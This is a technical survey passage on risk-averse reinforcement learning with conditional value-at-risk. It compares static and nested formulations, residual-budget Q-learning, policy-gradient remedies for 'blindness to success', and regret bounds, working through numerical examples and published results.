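A policy is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, whatever has happened in between. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that whether a policy meets this condition depends on the risk measure used at the later stages. This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Shapiro and Li, like Lim and Malik, class static CVaR as time-inconsistent, while Gagne and Dayan class it as time-consistent.

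If the first reward was 0, someone who applies $q = 0.5$ afresh to the remaining choice will prefer the sure 4 and consider the planned gamble a mistake, while someone who applies the implied level of 1 will agree with the plan. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a 2016 proof by Godin that static CVaR is time-consistent, under technical conditions, if the level may vary over time, but adds that deriving the right sequence of levels is not trivial. An agent that carries the residual budget follows its original plan without needing this sequence. The plan appears inconsistent only to an observer who keeps reapplying the original $q$.

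An agent with a fixed risk level can abandon its plans. In one of Gagne and Dayan's decision trees, a move to the right pays 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, with $q = 0.1$, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and the plan to take the 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second choice, the gamble alone has a CVaR of −2, so it takes the 0.

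Nested CVaR is time-consistent, since the agent builds each evaluation out of the later ones. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only measures built by this kind of iteration are time-consistent. In the table above, however, gambling only after a 10 ties for the best nested score, because at $q = 0.5$ the first step's CVaR ignores the good branch. After a 10, an agent following this policy would find that its planned option was worth 3.2 when another was worth 4. Shapiro and Li trace such failures to risk measures that can stay the same when some outcomes improve. The agent can avoid the problem by choosing the best action in every state, including states that don't affect the score.

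Time consistency is also a weaker reason to favour a policy than it seems. Shapiro and Li show that, for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct later risk measures under which it is time-consistent. Its consistency therefore matters to an operator only if those measures reflect something worth caring about.

### How nesting compounds

A nested agent's caution depends on the number of steps as well as on $q$. Gagne and Dayan consider a chain in which each step pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At $q = 0.1$, the worst tenth of a single step's outcomes are all losses, so each step is worth −1 and ten steps are worth −10. A return of −10 requires ten losses in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion. The static CVaR of the same ten steps at the same level is about 4.3, because losses in some steps usually come with gains in others.

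A nested agent can make strange choices. Gagne and Dayan added a possible loss of 5 to their decision tree, with a probability of about one in ten thousand as seen from the start. The nested agent at $q = 0.1$ accepted a certain loss of 4 at the start to avoid it.

However, nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of three steps, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode with nothing. At $q = 0.1$, early endings make up half of each step's tail, so each step halves the value and the nested CVaR is 0.125. But the chance of ending early within the three steps is about 14%, so the worst tenth of episodes all return nothing and the static CVaR is 0. An operator therefore cannot treat the nested CVaR as a lower bound on the static CVaR.

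### The usual rule in distributional learning

An agent with a learned distribution of returns can apply fixed-level choice directly, and many do. During training, when the agent updates its estimate for one state, it also assumes that it will choose the next action by the same rule. Lim and Malik proved that applying CVaR again at every step in this way leads in general to neither the nested nor the static optimum, even when the best policy needs no memory of past rewards.

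Their counterexamples use a lottery with two draws that pays 1 unless both draws are bad. If each draw is independently bad with probability 0.4, the lottery pays nothing with probability 0.16. Its static CVaR at $q = 0.3$ is therefore $0.14/0.3 \approx 0.47$.

Suppose first that the agent must choose at the start between this lottery and a sure 0.01. An agent using the usual rule compares 0.47 with 0.01 and picks the lottery. A nested agent values the lottery at 0, because after one bad outcome, the worst 30% of the remaining outcomes yield nothing, so it takes the 0.01. The usual rule therefore does not find the nested optimum in this case.

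If the choice instead comes after the first stroke, an agent following the usual rule considers only what lies ahead, calculates a CVaR of 0 for carrying on, and takes the 0.01. The episode then has a 0.4 probability of ending at 0.01, and its static CVaR is 0.01, although 0.47 was available.

The repair restores the threshold. At the start, the agent picks the action with the highest CVaR and sets the threshold to that action's VaR. It then updates the threshold like a residual budget and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. The training update chooses the next action the same way.

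The repair takes little extra computation because the agent still keeps a single return distribution for each state and action, whatever the threshold. But the true distribution generally depends on the threshold, because the threshold affects the agent's later choices. Lim and Malik's guarantee covers only problems with a unique best policy that depends on the state alone. For these problems, they show that, under a further condition, the right answer is a stable point of the update, but they leave open whether training reaches it. The guarantee does not cover the two-step example, where the best second action depends on the first reward, although they report that their method found policies of this kind in simple problems.

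The experiments support the repair. In one, the agent chose three times between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over the whole episode, the riskier reward is better for $q$ above about 0.63, because variations in independent rewards partly cancel. For the last step alone, the safer reward is better up to about 0.83. Between those levels, the usual rule is too cautious and chooses the safer reward at the last step. The repaired agent had a higher CVaR than the usual one at every level tested. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, using real prices from 2016 to 2019, with the largest gap at small $q$. In the Atari game Asterix at $q = 0.25$, the usual rule did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both the mean and the CVaR, but that result comes from only three training runs of a single game.

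### Carrying the level instead of the budget

*Risk-sensitive and robust decision-making* (Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone, 2015) proposed a method that carries in the state the static agent's implied level at each point, instead of the budget. A level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a budget can be any size, so a table needs fewer entries. Many later algorithms build on this method, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can give wrong answers.

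However, the implied levels depend on the plan. If the agent in the two-step example always gambled, the levels at $q = 0.5$ would be 0.8 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 10, instead of 1 and 0. The method still computes the CVaR of a fixed policy correctly, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this. But to find the best policy, the method first picks the best action for every possible level and then looks for the worst way of distributing levels over the branches. This order gives the agent an unrealistic advantage, because its action can respond to each distribution of levels in turn.

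In their counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal chance, and $q = 0.5$. One state gives a reward of 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Taking the 0 gives a static CVaR of 0, and gambling gives −14, so the best possible value is 0. The method instead returns 4, using levels of 0.6 in the state with the choice and 0.4 in the other. Raising the 0.6 to 1 would give the correct value for taking the sure 0, but at that level the method switches to the gamble, because its average is 40. At 0.6 the two actions tie, so an agent following the method could pick the gamble and get a static CVaR of −14 instead of 4.

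A finer grid of levels does not help. Hau and colleagues suggest that others missed the flaw because the method works for evaluation. It can also give the right answer by chance in optimisation, as it does in the two-step example at $q = 0.5$, where it returns the correct 7.6. The flaw does not affect methods that track the accumulated reward or the residual budget.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true static CVaR, so any error makes the policy's worst outcomes look better than they are. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy based on state and current level is optimal for every starting level, and they advise training for particular levels. The budget table avoids this limitation because different starting levels can select different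 starting budgets, which then lead to different actions.

### Changing the setting mid-episode

Suppose the static agent in the two-step example starts with its best budget of 12 and receives the good first reward. Its residual budget is now 2, and it is about to take the sure 4. After this good start, the operator wants to hold the agent to a higher standard and adds 6 to the residual budget, raising it to 8. The sure 4 now falls short by 4, while the gamble falls short by $0.2 \times 18 = 3.6$ on average, so the agent gambles. It gives up a certain return of 14 and accepts a one-in-five chance of ending with 0.

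Adding 6 has the same effect as telling the agent that its first reward was 4 instead of 10. If the operator did this after every good start, the agent would always gamble, and its static CVaR at $q = 0.5$ would drop from 7.6 to 5.2.

Operators may be more likely to step in after a bad start. The residual budget is then 12, and an operator who wants more caution can subtract 5, which brings the budget below the switching point of 7.5. The agent then takes the sure 4 instead of the planned gamble. But the gamble made the tail acceptable, so an operator who always intervened this way would lower the CVaR from 7.6 to 4.

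Changing $q$ itself is less direct, because a static agent uses $q$ only to select the starting budget. A new value has no effect until some part of the system converts it into a new residual budget. The system can either repeat the search for the whole episode and subtract the rewards so far, or treat the present moment as a new start. These methods can give different budgets even if $q$ has not changed. After a bad first reward, repeating the whole-episode search at $q = 0.5$ leaves the residual budget at 12 and the agent gambles. Restarting at $q = 0.5$ resets the budget to 4 and the agent plays safe, so an operator could change what the agent does next just by re-entering the current setting.

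If the agent has learned values for a wide enough range of budgets, it will at least have values for the new one. The Q-learning method in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), for example, learns values for a grid of budget levels in one run.

### Choosing a reading

The main attraction of static CVaR is that an operator can check it by running a thousand episodes, averaging the worst fraction $q$ of the returns, and comparing the result with the agent's estimate. Moghimi and Ku find it easier to interpret because it limits the bad outcomes in a whole episode instead of assuming a worst case at every step. It suits an operator who cares about totals, such as a trading desk with an annual result, but it suits a delivery robot less well if losing time early in the day makes the robot take more risks around pedestrians in the afternoon. The boundaries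 of the episode also matter, since splitting the day in two resets the budget at noon.

An agent using nested CVaR needs no record of past rewards, and it keeps to its plan when it re-evaluates it with the same measure. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that nested measures are typically hard to interpret. Much of the difficulty comes from their dependence on the number of steps. The same $q$ may have very different effects on a controller that decides ten times a second and one that decides once a second.

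Fixed-level choice is the easiest method to implement, and several robots with an adjustable risk level use it. The agent also responds to a change in the level at once and in the direction an operator would expect. In the two-step example, it switches from the sure 4 to the gamble as $q$ passes 0.55, whatever the first reward was. But the level describes only the next choice and doesn't show how bad the worst episodes will be. That seems a serious defect for an operator who wants to limit how badly whole episodes go.

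It is not clear which reading people naturally use. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 participants in a well-known task with two decisions per trial and fitted a risk level to each person. Allowing for risk aversion improved the fit for about 40% of them, many of whom had a level below 0.2. All three readings gave equivalent results because the task is too short to tell them apart.

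## Learning action values with the budget in the state

An agent that does not know the true probabilities can estimate the smallest expected shortfalls $W_t(s,y)$ by running Q-learning on the enlarged state. Let $U_t(s,y,a)$ be the expected final shortfall after action $a$ in state $s$ with residual budget $y$. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of $U_t(s,y,a)$ towards

$$\min_{a'} U_{t+1}(s',\,y-r,\,a')$$

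where $U_{T+1} = (y)^+$ after the last step.

In ordinary Q-learning, the reward $r$ is a separate term in this target. Here the reward only changes the residual budget, and the agent gets no signal about the value of that change until the episode ends. With $\eta$ near the VaR, roughly a share $1-q$ of episodes have no shortfall, so at $q = 0.05$ about 19 in 20 score zero, whether they cleared the threshold by one point or by a hundred. A zero shows that the episode stayed out of the tail, but the agent's estimate of how bad the tail is depends on the one episode in 20 that has a shortfall. Kim and Min argue that the resulting noise is a main reason why CVaR methods need so much experience.

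### Blindness to success

Policy-gradient methods have a more severe version of this problem. They adjust the policy's parameters directly, making actions more or less likely according to the returns that followed. The standard CVaR version runs a batch of $N$ episodes, estimates the VaR $\hat v$ from their returns, and changes the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le \hat v}(G_i - \hat v)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

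The sum covers only the episodes in the tail, and none of the weights $G_i - \hat v$ is positive. The agent can learn to avoid what it did in its worst episodes, but it learns nothing from an action that led to a high return. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

They demonstrated it in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The expected payment is only 6.4, so the short path has the highest mean return. But the payment averages about 76 over the worst 5% of crossings, so the long path is better at $q = 0.05$. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch,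 but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer that path.

In most updates, the worst episodes were those in which the agent wandered about and met neither the guard nor the target. They all had a return of −32, so every weight $G_i - \hat v$ was zero and the policy did not change. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if the worst share $\beta$ of its returns are all equal. When $\beta$ is larger than $q$, the policy can change only if sampling error pushes $\hat v$ above that shared return. They prove that the probability of this within $n$ updates is at most $n e^{-2N(\beta - q)^2}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes in a batch. For $q = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and batches of 400 episodes, this bound is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches don't help, because they reduce the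 sampling error.

Their remedy begins training at a risk level of 1 and lowers it to the target over the first 80% of training, so that early updates include the successes. Alone, this taught the agent the short path, which is best for a nearly risk-neutral agent. The agent learned the long path only when the training procedure also made guards more common and their penalties larger, and reweighted the episodes to correct for the change. In a driving task at $q = 0.01$, the combination reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. But it requires some control over the environment's randomness, which is much easier in a simulator.

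An agent with a budget in its state can likewise fail to distinguish between behaviours. At $\eta = -32$, wandering and taking the long path both have a shortfall of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the long path. To distinguish them, it also needs values for higher budgets.

### Splitting the shortfall into a value and a probability

Kim and Min's method, predictive CVaR Q-learning, replaces $U$ with two functions. Write $R_{t:T}$ for the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The predictive tail value $f$ and the predictive tail probability $g$ are

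$$f_t(s,y,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R_{t:T} \le y\}\,R_{t:T}\big], \qquad g_t(s,y,a) = P\big[R_{t:T} \le y\big]$$

given the state, residual budget and action at step $t$. The condition $R_{t:T} \le y$ means that the whole episode's return will be at or below $\eta$. So $g$ is the probability that the episode ends in the tail, and $f$ is the expected remaining return with every other episode counted as zero.

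The shortfall is $y - R_{t:T}$ in the tail and zero elsewhere, which gives

$$U_t(s,y,a) = y\,g_t(s,y,a) - f_t(s,y,a)$$

The greedy action is therefore the one that maximises $f - gy$. This action has the smallest expected shortfall, so the split changes how the agent learns but not its objective.

The recursions follow from the fact that $R_{t:T} \le y$ exactly when $R_{t+1:T} \le y - r$:

$$g_t(s,y,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_{t+1}(s',\,y-r,\,a')\big]$$

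$$f_t(s,y,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_{t+1}(s',\,y-r,\,a') + r\,g_{t+1}(s',\,y-r,\,a')\big]$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. After the last step $f$ is 0, and $g$ is 1 if $y \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise.

In the two-step example (a sure 4 against a gamble on 12 or −10), a starting budget of 12 gives these values at the second step.

| First reward | $y$ | Option | $g$ | $f$ | $f - gy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
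| 0 | 12 | sure 4 | 1 | 4 | −8 |
| 0 | 12 | gamble | 1 | 7.6 | **−4.4** |
| 10 | 2 | sure 4 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 10 | 2 | gamble | 0.2 | −2 | −2.4 |

The agent gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 4 after a 10, as before. One step earlier, the recursions give $g_1 = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ and

$$f_1 = 0.5\,(7.6 + 0 \times 1) + 0.5\,(0 + 10 \times 0) = 3.8$$

Then $f_1 - 12 g_1 = -2.2$, which matches the expected shortfall of 2.2 found earlier.

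The term $r\,g$ gives the agent a signal at every step by weighting each reward, as soon as it arrives, by the chance that the episode will end in the tail. A reward counts in full if the episode is certain to end in the tail and not at all if the episode is safe, as with the first reward of 10 above. If the chance is 0.3, a reward of 5 counts as 1.5.

The delay remains, but it is now in $g$, whose recursion has no reward term and which receives outside information only at the end of the episode. Kim and Min argue that a probability is easier to learn than an expected shortfall. The agent in effect counts how often episodes end in the tail instead of fitting a few widely varying amounts, and $g$ always lies between 0 and 1. This seems reasonable, but any error in $g$ also enters every update of $f$.

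At regular intervals the agent updates $\eta$ by searching a grid of budgets for the highest value of

$$\max_a \big\{\,f_1(s_1,\eta,a) + \eta\,\big(q - g_1(s_1,\eta,a)\big)\big\}$$

This is the earlier score $q\eta - W_1(\eta)$ written in terms of $f$ and $g$, and the method uses $q$ nowhere else. At $q = 0.5$ and $\eta = 12$, $g_1$ equals $q$, so the second term is zero and the score is $f_1 = 3.8$, as before. Kim and Min prove that, if $f$ and $g$ are exact for the current policy, switching to the greedy rule never lowers the CVaR attainable at any risk level, provided the agent then chooses the best starting budget.

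Their proofs assume that the remaining return has no point masses, meaning no single value has positive probability, and they warn that $g$ can jump otherwise. The example violates this assumption. For the gamble, lowering $y$ from 12 to 11.99 cuts $g$ from 1 to 0.2 and $f$ from 7.6 to −2. But $f - gy$ only changes from −4.4 to −4.398, and the recursions still give the right answers, so the assumption seems stronger than necessary for the recursions. The jumps are mainly a problem for an agent that approximates $f$ and $g$ with smooth functions, because its errors in $f$ and $g$ may no longer cancel. Point masses are not unusual, since every tail barrier is one.

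### One transition, many budgets

Kim and Min's agent stores each step as the rewards so far, the state, the action, the new reward and the next state. The record does not need to include a budget. The environment does not react to the budget, and the residual budget always changes by exactly the reward received. For any candidate budget $\eta'$, the agent can therefore work out what the residual budget would have been before and after the step:

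$$y = \eta' - R_{1:t-1}, \qquad y' = \eta' - R_{1:t}$$

It then updates $f$ and $g$ at $(s,y)$ using their values at $(s',y')$, and repeats this for every budget on the grid. This relabelling relies on Q-learning being off-policy, because each update uses the greedy next action for the relabelled budget, whatever action the agent took.

Suppose an episode of the two-step example gives rewards of 10 and then 4. It has no shortfall with a budget of 12, but falls short by 6 with a budget of 20. An episode that has zero shortfall at one budget, like every other success, can therefore be informative at a higher one.

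Relabelling can also solve the maze problem. An episode that reaches the target by the long path returns at least −16, so it has no shortfall at $\eta = -16$, while an episode spent wandering falls short by 16. Once an agent has accurate values for both $\eta = -16$ and $\eta = -32$, its search over $\eta$ will choose the higher budget, −16.

Relabelling cannot provide information about actions the agent has never tried. An agent that always starts from a low budget may never take a bold action, and it then has no data for estimating its values at high budgets. Kim and Min therefore also draw the starting budget at random during training.

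In both test problems the grid has 251 budgets, so each transition provides 251 updates to each function. The comparison method, which learns $U$ directly, also relabels its transitions.

### How much experience a small risk level requires

Kim and Min prove that their updates point in the right direction, but not how many episodes they take. Theoretical work on that question measures regret. Over $K$ learning episodes, regret adds up how far the CVaR of each episode's policy $\pi_k$ was below the best possible:

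$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}^*_q - \mathrm{CVaR}_q(\pi_k)\big)$$

If regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, the average gap per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* gives regret bounds for the CVaR-UCBVI algorithm. The problem has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The agent knows the reward distributions but not the transition probabilities, and all returns lie between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and works backwards from the last step to compute expected shortfalls for every state, budget and action. From each shortfall it subtracts a bonus that shrinks as it gains experience with that state and action, which makes unfamiliar actions look safer and leads the agent to try them. It then picks the starting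 budget with the best score and acts to minimise the adjusted shortfalls.

In the simplest version, the exploration bonus does not depend on the budget. The agent already knows how the budget changes, so it has nothing to explore in that dimension. Relabelling also relies on knowing how the budget changes.

For $q$ below ½, the same work proves that in some problems no algorithm can keep its expected regret below the order of $\sqrt{SAK/q}$. The argument uses only two options. One pays 1 with probability $1-q$ and 0 otherwise, and the other succeeds slightly more often. At $q = 0.05$, success rates of 95% and 95.5% give CVaRs of 0 and 0.1. The CVaRs differ greatly, but the agent needs on the order of 2,000 trials to tell the options apart.

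CVaR-UCBVI comes close to this limit. For arbitrary returns, the leading term of its bound is $\sqrt{SAK}/q$, ignoring logarithms. If every policy's return has a probability density that stays above some positive minimum, this improves to $\sqrt{SAK/q}$. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average gap grows in proportion to $1/q^2$ under the first bound and $1/q$ under the second. At $q = 0.05$, that means 400 and 20 times as many episodes, respectively, as at $q = 1$.

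The 2023 analysis left open whether the density condition was necessary. The note *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, August 2026) shows that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without it. The bound depends on the variance of the final shortfall. Since rewards are not negative, a budget of 0 has no shortfall and a score of 0. The budget the agent chooses must score at least as well, which is possible only if its estimated expected shortfall is at most $q$. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed its mean and is therefore at most $q$ plus the estimation error. The 2023 analysis bounded this variance by 1 for returns without a density, and needed the density condition to show that the chosen budget was close to the true VaR.

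This settles the leading term, but smaller terms in the bound still grow as $1/q$. Chen calculates that the leading term dominates only when $K$ exceeds both $S^2A^2H^4/q^2$ and $S^3AH^2/q$, roughly. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $q = 0.05$, the first threshold is 6.4 billion episodes. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but we can infer little from the bound about training runs of ordinary length.

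Counting states one by one is also hopeless when there are very many of them. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* covers problems in which each transition probability is the inner product of two vectors of length $d$, which the agent has to learn. It proves that a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^7A^2d^4}{q^2\epsilon^2}$$

is enough, up to logarithms, to find a policy whose CVaR is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of states does not appear in the formula, but the dependence on $q$ is again $1/q^2$. This is a bound on the experience needed to find one good policy, not a regret bound, so it does not limit how badly the agent performs while it learns.

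None of these results applies to predictive CVaR Q-learning, which explores by acting at random instead of using a bonus.

### Policy gradients that use every episode

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the episodes above the tail but caps their returns at $C$. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(G,C)]$. Because $\min(G,C) = C - (C-G)^+$, this also minimises the expected shortfall below $C$, so the cap is a tail-risk budget. Mead and colleagues prove that if $C$ is the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises the capped return is also CVaR-optimal.

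The agent again gets a signal at every step. Its adjusted reward is the change in the capped running total:

$$\min(R_{1:t},\,C) - \min(R_{1:t-1},\,C)$$

With a cap of 12 on total reward, rewards of 10 and then 4 become 10 and 2. The calculation uses only what the agent has earned, so it needs no predicted probability.

In practice nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the method moves $C$ towards the VaR of each new batch. This alone would not prevent blindness. If the VaR is −32 because the agent mostly wanders, the cap lowers the return of every success to −32 too. The method therefore sets a minimum for $C$, usually slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. Mead and colleagues compared the method with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, that trains only on the worst share $q$ of episodes.

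| Task | $q$ | Return capping | PPO on the worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, continuous positions | 0.05 | safe path in 6 of 6 runs | safe path in 2 of 6 runs |
| Maze, discrete positions | 0.2 | safe path, in about half the steps | safe path |
| Driving on a road network | 0.05 | similar CVaR | similar, but 2 of 8 runs never learned to reach the goal |
| Betting game | 0.2 | higher CVaR | lower CVaR |
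| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | lands on the safe side | lands there, but far too cautiously |

The minimum cap mattered a lot in both mazes. In the continuous maze, the theoretically correct value, −3.7, worked poorly, while values near that of doing nothing worked well. A high cap makes path length important from the start, and Mead and colleagues think this draws the agent to the short path before it has discovered the long one. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing value was too low to work consistently, so they used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 training steps to obtain. An operator who changes the task may therefore have to retune the cap.

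Luo and Delage use quantiles to get information from successful episodes. CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels below $q$, so they maximise

$$\omega\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q + (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_{\beta}\big]$$

with $\beta$ uniform between 0 and $q$ and $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The two parts are equal, so the objective is still CVaR. But an agent can learn the VaR part one step at a time from all its data. It draws a level $\beta$ at the start of the episode and takes the estimated $\beta$-quantile of the return as its target. After each reward it updates the target in the same way as a residual budget, and the new level is the lowest one at which the estimated quantile for the new state reaches the target. In the simplest form of the update, an action gets a credit of $\beta$ if the outcome is at or above the current quantile estimate and a penalty of $1-\beta$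 if it is below. Every step of every episode contributes, whatever the final return.

The policy depends only on the ordinary state, so it does not get the improvement in CVaR that the residual budget brought in the two-step example. Luo and Delage also leave open whether their quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting point.

They tested the method in a maze at $q = 0.1$, and in Lunar Lander and a pole-balancing task at $q = 0.2$, with ten runs per method and 20 episodes per update. It was the only method that consistently took the long path in the maze and almost always landed on the safe side in Lunar Lander. Return capping earned high returns in all three tasks but did not reliably avoid the risky option. The maze comparison may be unfair to return capping, because its cap there was the true VaR of the best policy, and Mead and colleagues had found that a minimum cap at this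 value led to the short path in their own mazes.

### The cost of the extra dimension

The same experiments suggest that predictive CVaR Q-learning may be hard to use with neural networks. Luo and Delage included an earlier policy-gradient method by Kim and Min that relies on a learned tail probability much like $g$. With neural networks, it made some early progress in the maze and then failed, and it never learned a reasonable policy in Lunar Lander. Luo and Delage attribute this to the difficulty of approximating a probability that depends on the rewards so far. Kim and Min stored $f$ and $g$ in tables for their Q-learning method and left its extension to deep networks to future work.

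They also acknowledge that learning two functions and keeping $\eta$ up to date takes extra work. Both functions have to be accurate, because the agent chooses actions using $f - gy$. At $y = 100$, an error of 0.01 in $g$ changes an action's score by 1, which may be more than the difference between two actions' scores.

The budget is continuous even if the original problem has only a few states, so any table has to round it to a grid. The designer must choose the grid's range and spacing in units of reward before training, and each transition then requires one update for every budget on the grid. For CVaR-UCBVI, Chen shows that rounding rewards to a grid of width $w$ adds at most $KHw/q$ to the regret, where $K$ is the number of episodes, so a smaller $q$ requires a finer grid. The 2023 analysis suggests a width of $1/\sqrt{K}$, which makes computing time grow as $K^2$.

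## Randomising the budget or the risk level during exploration

Relabelling cannot help with paths the agent has never taken, and an agent that always starts with a cautious budget may never take the riskier ones. Several methods therefore vary the budget or risk level during training, even if the operator will eventually want a single setting.

### A random starting budget

Kim and Min call their version two-way exploration. The agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$, as in ordinary Q-learning, and it also draws its starting budget from a normal distribution:

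$$Y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta,\, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the agent's current estimate of the best budget and $\sigma_k$ is the spread in episode $k$. The agent draws one budget per episode and then acts on it as usual, so a high draw tends to make it take more risk throughout the episode. Every 500 iterations, a new search over budgets updates $\eta$, the centre of the distribution. The spread shrinks in steps until every episode starts with a budget of exactly $\eta$.

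| Decision tree, 5,000 episodes | Spread | Grid world, 15,000 episodes | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 500 | 3 | first 2,000 | 45 |
| next 500 | 2 | next 2,000 | 30 |
| next 500 | 1 | next 2,000 | 15 |
| last 3,500 | 0 | last 9,000 | 0 |

In the grid world, $\epsilon$ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 2,000 episodes, so the agent randomises only the starting budget for the next 4,000. In the tree, $\epsilon$ starts at 0.1 and is still about 0.02 when the budget randomisation ends.

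The spread is in units of reward, so a sensible value for one task may be useless in another. In the two-step example, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble on 12 or −10. At $q = 0.2$ the best budget is 4, and with that budget the agent never gambles. After a first reward of 0, it gambles only if it started with more than 7.5. With accurate values, the agent gambles in about one in 8,600 episodes when the spread is 1, about 6% when it is 3, and 23% when it is 10. Kim and Min suggest choosing the first spread from knowledge of the problem and finding the schedule by trial, as people already do for $\epsilon$.

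Half of all draws fall below $\eta$. In this example they add nothing, because every budget below 4 also leads to the sure reward.

### What random budgets add to relabelling

Relabelling already covers every budget on the grid, so a random starting budget adds very little to the range of budgets in the table. It mainly changes where the agent goes, and therefore which states, actions and past rewards are available for relabelling.

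Random actions also vary the agent's behaviour, but only one step at a time. With four possible moves and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent makes any particular non-greedy move with probability 0.025. A detour that needs four such moves in a row occurs about once in 2.6 million attempts. A different starting budget can change all four moves together, because the agent then follows a different plan from the start.

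Randomising the budget works only if the agent's values already differ between budgets in a useful way. If every entry in the table is zero, all actions tie at every budget, and an agent with a high budget is no bolder than one with a low budget. Random budgets therefore help an agent much more in following up a bold plan it has partly learned than in finding one from scratch.

### Results in a tree and a grid

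Kim and Min tested the method on two small problems, using $q = 0.1$ and storing values in tables for both. In one problem, a decision tree, the agent first receives a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It then has up to two chances to choose between a sure reward that ends the episode and an uncertain one with a higher mean.

The grid world has 8 rows and 10 columns, with the start and the goal in opposite bottom corners. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The reward is about 50 for reaching the goal, about −50 for hitting an obstacle, and −1 for every other move.

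| CVaR at $q = 0.1$ | Risk-neutral policy | Kim and Min's agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid world | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The agent closed about 90% of the gap between the risk-neutral policy and the best one in the tree, but only half of it in the grid world. Kim and Min describe the grid-world result as close to optimal, which seems generous. They also compared the agent's learning curves with those of a method that learns the expected shortfall directly. In the tree, averaged over ten training runs, that method varied a lot and settled on a worse policy. It was also more erratic than the agent in the grid world.

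The paper's own numbers confirm that it prints the best policy for the tree with the inequalities reversed. As printed, the agent takes the sure reward if the first reward is −0.2 or less. The best policy's VaR is 3.02, which is also the best starting budget. At a first reward of exactly −0.2 the agent is indifferent, so the two options have the same expected shortfall. The uncertain option can fall short, so the sure one must fall short as well, and after an even lower first reward it falls short by more. Under the printed rule, then, every episode with a first reward of −0.2 or less ends below 3.02. Such rewards have a probability of 11.5%, but only 10% of episodes can end below the VaR at $q = 0.1$. (Rounding does not explain the conflict, since the figure is still 10.6% if the true switching point is −0.25.)

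Under the corrected rule, the agent gambles after a low first reward, as the shortfall objective implies, and some of those episodes recover. The error is probably only in the text, because an agent that had learned the printed rule could hardly have come so close to the optimum.

### How much of the improvement comes from the random budgets

Kim and Min also ran the grid world with and without random budgets, and with and without pretraining. Pretraining fits the agent's tail values, tail probabilities and starting budget to existing episodes, such as those of a risk-neutral agent. The evidence is heat maps of where the agents went after 2,000 and 12,000 iterations.

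| | No pretraining | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed budget** | too little exploration, poor paths | found safer paths |
| **Random budgets** | still settled on poor local behaviour | found safer paths faster and more consistently |

Agents succeeded here only with pretraining, while random budgets made a successful agent learn faster. Kim and Min present random budgets as a way to mitigate blindness to success, but they say that agents without pretraining still had this problem. Pretraining starts the agent from episodes that reached the goal, much as Greenberg and colleagues started theirs at a risk level of 1. The main grid-world experiment also used pretraining, so the score of −55.84 does not show how random budgets perform without pretraining.

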